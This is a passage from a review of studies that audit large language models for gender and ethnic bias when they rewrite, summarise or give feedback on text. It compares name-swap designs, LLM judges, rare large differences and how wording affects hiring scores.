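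The rule is hard to apply to titles and family terms, which had the highest violation rates. "Mrs." is a gender cue, so a rewrite that adds "she" for Mrs. Thompson seems both to match a cue and to add a missing pronoun. Some of these violations may be inferences that most readers would make. The change is harder to defend where the writer had called Mrs. Thompson "they". In one such text, GPT-4o switched to "she" in its own sentences but left "they" inside a quotation. Occupations give the clearest evidence of stereotyping, because a term like "social worker" does not indicate gender.

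The texts are not strict pairs because writers chose their own content, so a text about a firefighter differs from one about a nurse in much more than the noun. Kotek and colleagues report slightly more misgendering for nouns associated with women than with men, but a difference that small could come from other differences between the texts. The main finding doesn't depend on pairs, since each rewrite is compared with its own original. An auditor who wanted pairs could send "My roommate, a nurse, is moving in with me" and "My roommate, an electrician, is moving in with me", and count the pronouns in the rewrites.

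The models also sometimes assigned people a gender that the text hadn't given. When one writer described in the first person how they had hunted on park land by mistake, GPT-4o wrote that a local hunter "found himself" in a confrontation. Another text began with Eli Thompson cooking dinner "for the husband", which a model changed to "her husband", apparently because it treated anyone with a husband as a woman. The researchers left these cases out of their main rates. These cases and other errors with neutral wording, such as reading a singular "they" as several people, made up 2.2% of the data. A model has little reason to mention a tenant's gender when rewriting their first-person letter to a landlord, but it would have one when summarizing that letter for the landlord.

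### Real requests replayed under different names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI ran the largest test of names. They took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent in late 2023 and early January 2024, and resent each one under different user names. They replayed only the first message of a chat, because what a user writes next depends on the first reply. For each prompt, they generated replies under two random names from each group, which allowed four comparisons.

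GPT-4o then judged each pair of replies without knowing which name had received which reply. It decided whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which reply would go to the woman and which to the man. The score is the share of pairs that match a stereotype minus the share that reverse it. For GPT-4o-mini, matches outnumbered reversals by about ten to one across tasks, so chance explains little of its score.

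On a random sample of chats, gender scores were below 0.1% for all six models, but they varied by task. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2% when asked to write a story, while the other five models stayed below 1% on every task. When the researchers ranked all 66 tasks by GPT-4o-mini's scores, writing a story came highest and paraphrasing a text lowest. Rewriting a text professionally was fifth from the bottom and checking grammar fifteenth from the bottom, but summarising was in the top half. A plausible reason is that the model has to invent everything in a story, whereas a draft already contains most of the answer's content.

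This is the best evidence so far that a stored name seldom leads to stereotyped edits, but it covers only some of the ways a rewrite of the tenant's letter could be biased. The researchers instructed the judge to disregard minor differences, so a slightly colder letter for Lakisha would not have counted. They also removed prompts that mentioned the user's name or implied a gender or ethnicity. This would have excluded a draft signed "Lakisha Washington", so the result applies to names stored in memory, not to names in a sign-off.

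GPT-4o-mini's scores were about twice as high when the name was stored in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in custom instructions, a profile that users can write about themselves. ChatGPT gives the model this profile with a note that it is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the lower scores. If so, a short instruction to ignore the profile removed about half the effect.

The researchers also looked for harmless differences in style. Across 100,000 random chats, the judge found simpler language in GPT-4o-mini's reply to the woman's name 52.1% of the time and in its reply to the man's name 47.9% of the time, with ties split evenly. When users wanted legal documents reviewed, the reply to the woman's name was less formal 52.4% of the time and the reply to the man's name 47.6% of the time. The published lists don't include professional rewriting. People agreed only loosely with the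 judge about which of two replies was simpler (a correlation of 0.48), so readers might not notice these differences at all. The judge found no significant difference by gender or ethnicity in accuracy, clarity, politeness or six other measures of quality.

Whether the judge can be trusted depends on the group. For each comparison, about 40 people rated each of roughly 50 pairs of replies:

| Groups compared | Correlation between judge and people | Pairs on which they agreed about direction |
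|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 42% |

The judge usually gave lower scores for ethnic stereotypes than for gender stereotypes. The models may have stereotyped less by ethnicity, or the judge may have been worse at recognising the ethnic stereotypes people object to. The exception was travel, where the models slightly favoured restaurants that matched the ethnicity suggested by the user's name.

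The judge could also be too strict. One request was for a short biography of someone who loves books. The reply to Kimberly used "her" and the reply to James used "he". The judge gave a 94% probability that this was a harmful stereotype, but only about 10% more of the raters saw a stereotype than saw a reversed one. Under the rule in *ProText*, both replies would count as gendering because the request contained no pronoun, so a study using that rule would score them the opposite way from a study using these raters.

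Eloundou and colleagues conclude that models from other developers would not have agreed with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. Llama 3.1 405B is an exception in their own figures, with a correlation of 0.69 on the Hispanic comparison and results about as good as GPT-4o's on the other three. The Hispanic correlation is based on only 43 pairs, but it is a reason to try more than one model as a judge on ethnicity.

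### Averages near zero and rare large differences

OpenAI's score, like the gap, is an average in which opposite differences cancel. For example, two chatbots could each rewrite 1,000 pairs of landlord messages and both have a gap of about zero. With the first, Emily's and Lakisha's letters never differ by more than 0.1 points of politeness. With the second, 960 pairs score the same, Emily's letter is 3 points better in 20 pairs, and Lakisha's is 3 points better in another 20. Averaging the absolute differences prevents the cancellation, but the second chatbot's average is still only 0.12 points, even though 40 tenants got a much worse letter than they would have under the other name.

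A small audit may miss such cases altogether. If 1% of pairs differ by 3 points, an audit of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). With 314 pairs, the chance falls to 4%.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) looked for rare differences of this kind in résumé summaries. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from an American government database of job tasks and matched them with real job advertisements. Four models summarised each résumé under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups. Three sentences of each summary had to state facts from the résumé, and a fourth explain how the applicant suited the job. The summaries were not allowed to reveal the applicant's name or gender, and almost none did. The researchers ran everything twice and, after removing faulty outputs, had 928,568 summaries. Their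 analysis of rare differences covers 57,808 matched groups of eight names.

On average, the names made almost no difference. The largest gap in length between any two groups was 0.71 tokens, in summaries of about 100 tokens. The largest gap in positive tone was about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of these gaps were statistically significant because there was so much data, but they were too small for a recruiter to notice.

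To study the extremes, the researchers scored the fourth sentence for agency, meaning how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes charge, and for subjectivity. They first measured how much a score changed when the same name went in twice. The threshold $\tau$ is the difference that only 5% of these repeats exceeded. They then calculated how much more often a change of name exceeded it:

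$$R = \frac{\Pr\left(|Y^{A} - Y^{B}| > \tau\right)}{\Pr\left(|Y^{A}_{1} - Y^{A}_{2}| > \tau\right)}$$

Here $Y^A$ and $Y^B$ are scores under two names, and $Y^A_1$ and $Y^A_2$ are scores from two runs under one name. If 9% of name changes shift the score by more than a set threshold, and 5% of repeat runs do, $R$ is 1.8. If the names have no effect, $R$ is 1. $R$ stayed close to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and was clearly higher for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. The substance of the factual sentences changed little, so the instability was mostly in how the models praised the applicant.

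These changes can be slight. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama's summary mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The software that measured agency gave the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90. Most readers would find them about equally assertive, so part of the instability may come from the software rather than the summaries.

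Changing the name also tended to affect summaries that were already unstable. Among the groups in which a change of name caused a large difference, 72 to 88% also showed a large difference when the same name was used twice. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that a company could run each résumé twice under its real name and send it to a person if the two summaries differ greatly. This would catch about three-quarters of the risky cases without anyone having to know the applicant's ethnicity.

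Whether ethnicity itself matters is less clear. The researchers found that two names from the same ethnic group were less likely to produce a large difference than names from different groups, and took this as a sign that the models react to the difference in ethnicity. But everyone in an ethnic group had the same surname, such as Washington for all the Black applicants, so names from the same group differed only in the first name, while names from different groups differed in both. Varying the surnames within each group would separate the effect of ethnicity from the effect of changing both names.

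### From wording to hiring scores

To see whether the wording matters later, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score how well the applicants in 5,000 of the matched groups fitted the job, from 1 to 10. The judges read the résumé, only the evaluative sentence, or the full summary by Gemma. If $k$ of the eight names in a group reach the pass mark, the share of name pairs that get different decisions is

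$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

because eight names form 28 pairs. If six of the eight pass, 12 of the 28 pairs, or 43%, get different decisions. With a pass mark of 6, the averages were:

| Judge | What it read | Groups whose scores differed by 2 points or more | Name pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
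| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

Scores varied much more when the judges saw only the evaluative sentence than when they saw the full summary or the résumé. Scores varied about as much with the full summary as with the résumé, so the facts mostly kept the scores consistent. The exception was the tenth of groups whose evaluative sentences varied most in agency. Scores differed by 2 points or more in 15.2% of those groups with the full summary, compared with 7.2% with the résumé. Larger differences in agency also went with larger differences in score.

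This is stronger evidence of a link between wording and scores than of one between names and scores. The highest and lowest of eight scores will differ by chance even if the name stays the same, and none of the three conditions repeated one name eight times to measure that difference. A single sentence also gives a judge less information, which could make its scores vary more whatever the name.

Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges read the résumés with names attached, but no group had a significant advantage when GPT-4o-mini read only the evaluative sentence. Summarising had hidden the names from the judge, which removed the consistent bias but left scores that depended on luck. Nghiem and colleagues consider this unfair as well, because the same applicant could pass or fail depending on the name. This differs from discrimination against a group, though, so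 an auditor should report it separately, listing the rate of large differences under one repeated name beside the rate under two names.

### Feedback for students with a stated identity

Models react far more visibly when a prompt states who the writer is. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by middle-school students. The models wrote feedback for the student to act on rather than rewriting the essays. The prompt asked for comments that would best address the student's needs, and some versions added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White".

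The comments on the same essays changed in ways that followed stereotypes. Students whom the prompt described as Black got more praise, more references to personal experience, and fewer comments about evidence, claims and spelling. One comment addressed them as "young Black leaders". Students described as Hispanic got more reminders about correct English, while those described as White got more advice on argument and evidence, which often improves an essay. The word "love" was typical of comments to girls, as in "I love your confidence".

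For each description, the researchers listed the 20 words that most distinguished its comments, then calculated what percentage of all the words came from that list, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic. Adjusted for the students' real backgrounds and essay scores, the results were approximately:

| Word list | No description | Comparison description | Description that matches the list |
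|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 1.4% (white) | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0% (white) | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 2.8% (white) | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 5.7% (male) | 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 6.8% (motivated) | 10.1% |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect. The researchers chose the words because they were frequent in a set of comments and then counted them in that same set, so an increase was almost certain to appear. They could have avoided this by choosing the words from the comments on half of the essays and counting them in the comments on the other half. Still, the quoted comments leave little doubt that the models responded to the descriptions.

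The prompt also encouraged this response, because a model asked to address a student's needs and told only that the student is Black will probably use race as a hint about those needs. When Tan and colleagues replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha and Juan, the effects were smaller, less consistent and often hard to tell from noise. Few tenants would state their ethnicity, so the weaker result for names is a better guide to what they would get.

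Career advice also changes with the user's stated identity, though the evidence is thinner. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, put 30 questions to GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B under eight descriptions, such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Neither model refused to answer any question. GPT-4 used significantly more hedges, such as "might" and "could", with younger men, while Llama's answers varied more in how positive they sounded. The researchers collected only one answer per question and description, so they had no noise floor. Answers were about 120 to 150 words long, so one extra "might" raises an answer's hedging rate by around 0.7 per hundred words.

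### Gendered wording in German résumés

A German study found no such broad difference in tone. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave models 30 anonymous questionnaires from a job-matching company and asked for a full résumé from each, under 40 German and Turkish names. The models had to invent jobs and dates to fill the gaps, so the task was composition rather than editing. The researchers counted agentic and communal words and found no consistent difference between men's and women's names in any model family.

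That contrasts with earlier research, cited by Nghiem and colleagues, in which models framed women and men differently in reference letters. The tasks may explain the contrast, since a reference letter mostly describes character, whereas these résumés had to follow answers about skills that were the same for every name. The German study also had only 30 questionnaires and didn't test whether the differences were small enough to ignore.

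The word counts did miss something. The researchers deleted the names, converted feminine job titles to a common form, and trained a simple classifier to guess from the remaining words whether a résumé had carried a man's or a woman's name. They tested it on questionnaires that it had not seen in training. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Model that wrote the résumés | Gender guessed correctly | German or Turkish name guessed correctly |
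|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

Most of the signal came from a few synonyms. All three models used *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a skilled worker, more often for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini used *Fachmann* more often, and Gemini used *Profi* more often. German grammar could explain this without bias. *Fachmann* is the ordinary word for a man, and a model that avoids the feminine form *Fachfrau* as awkward would use *Fachkraft* instead. The clean-up merged *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* into one form but left *Fachkraft* unchanged, so the difference remained.

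Even if a classifier can tell two sets of texts apart, neither set is necessarily worse. Leininger and colleagues make the same point about hiring. If an applicant's gender is recoverable, a biased screening system could use it, but that doesn't prove that any system does. For the landlord's letter, an auditor could train a classifier on the rewrites to find words that nobody thought to list, and then ask landlords whether those words matter.

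### Comparing the audits

The audits differ in so many ways at once that their results can't be ranked on one scale:

| Study | Task | Cue | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotek and colleagues | Rewriting | Nouns and pronouns for a person in the text | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Stereotyped gender added when none was given |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 66 tasks, including rewriting | User's name in memory or profile | Six OpenAI models | Harmful gender stereotypes in under 0.1% of random chats |
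| Nghiem and colleagues | Summarising | Name on a résumé | GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models | Averages equal, with extra large differences in the open-weight models |
| Tan and colleagues | Feedback | Stated identity, or a name | Two GPT and two Llama models | Stereotyped comments, much weaker with names |
| Amiri-Margavi and colleagues | Advice | Stated identity | GPT-4, Llama-3.1-70B | No refusals, some differences in tone |
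| Leininger and colleagues | Composing | Name | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 | No broad difference in tone, but gender recoverable |

Whether an audit finds bias in a model can depend on which outcome it measures. In three of the studies, which all tested GPT-4o-mini, the results differed by outcome. The model produced almost no harmful stereotypes in English chats, and changing the name altered its summaries hardly more than rerunning the same name did. But a classifier could tell the gender of the input name from the model's German résumés four times out of five. These findings are compatible because a preference for one neutral noun over another is not harmful in itself and is too small to change a tone score.

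Stated identities usually have a larger effect than names. In one study, they changed the feedback on the same essays more than names did. Names in a sign-off had no significant effect on the complexity of emails in Van Koevering and Field's experiment, and the larger salary gaps that Keita and colleagues reported came from names combined with descriptions of the applicant. But a stated identity doesn't always have the larger effect. When Eloundou and colleagues replaced the name with a profile that said "I'm a woman", the size of the effect changed but the ranking of tasks hardly did, with a correlation of 0.98 across 12 tasks.

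Training also has a large effect. Eloundou and colleagues compared four of their models before and after reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. Harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before reinforcement learning as after. Every model in the table dates from 2025 or earlier, and the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues found that the direction of a name gap can reverse from one model generation to the next. An auditor who wants to know how a current chatbot edits Lakisha's letter can therefore reuse these studies' designs but has to collect new rewrites.
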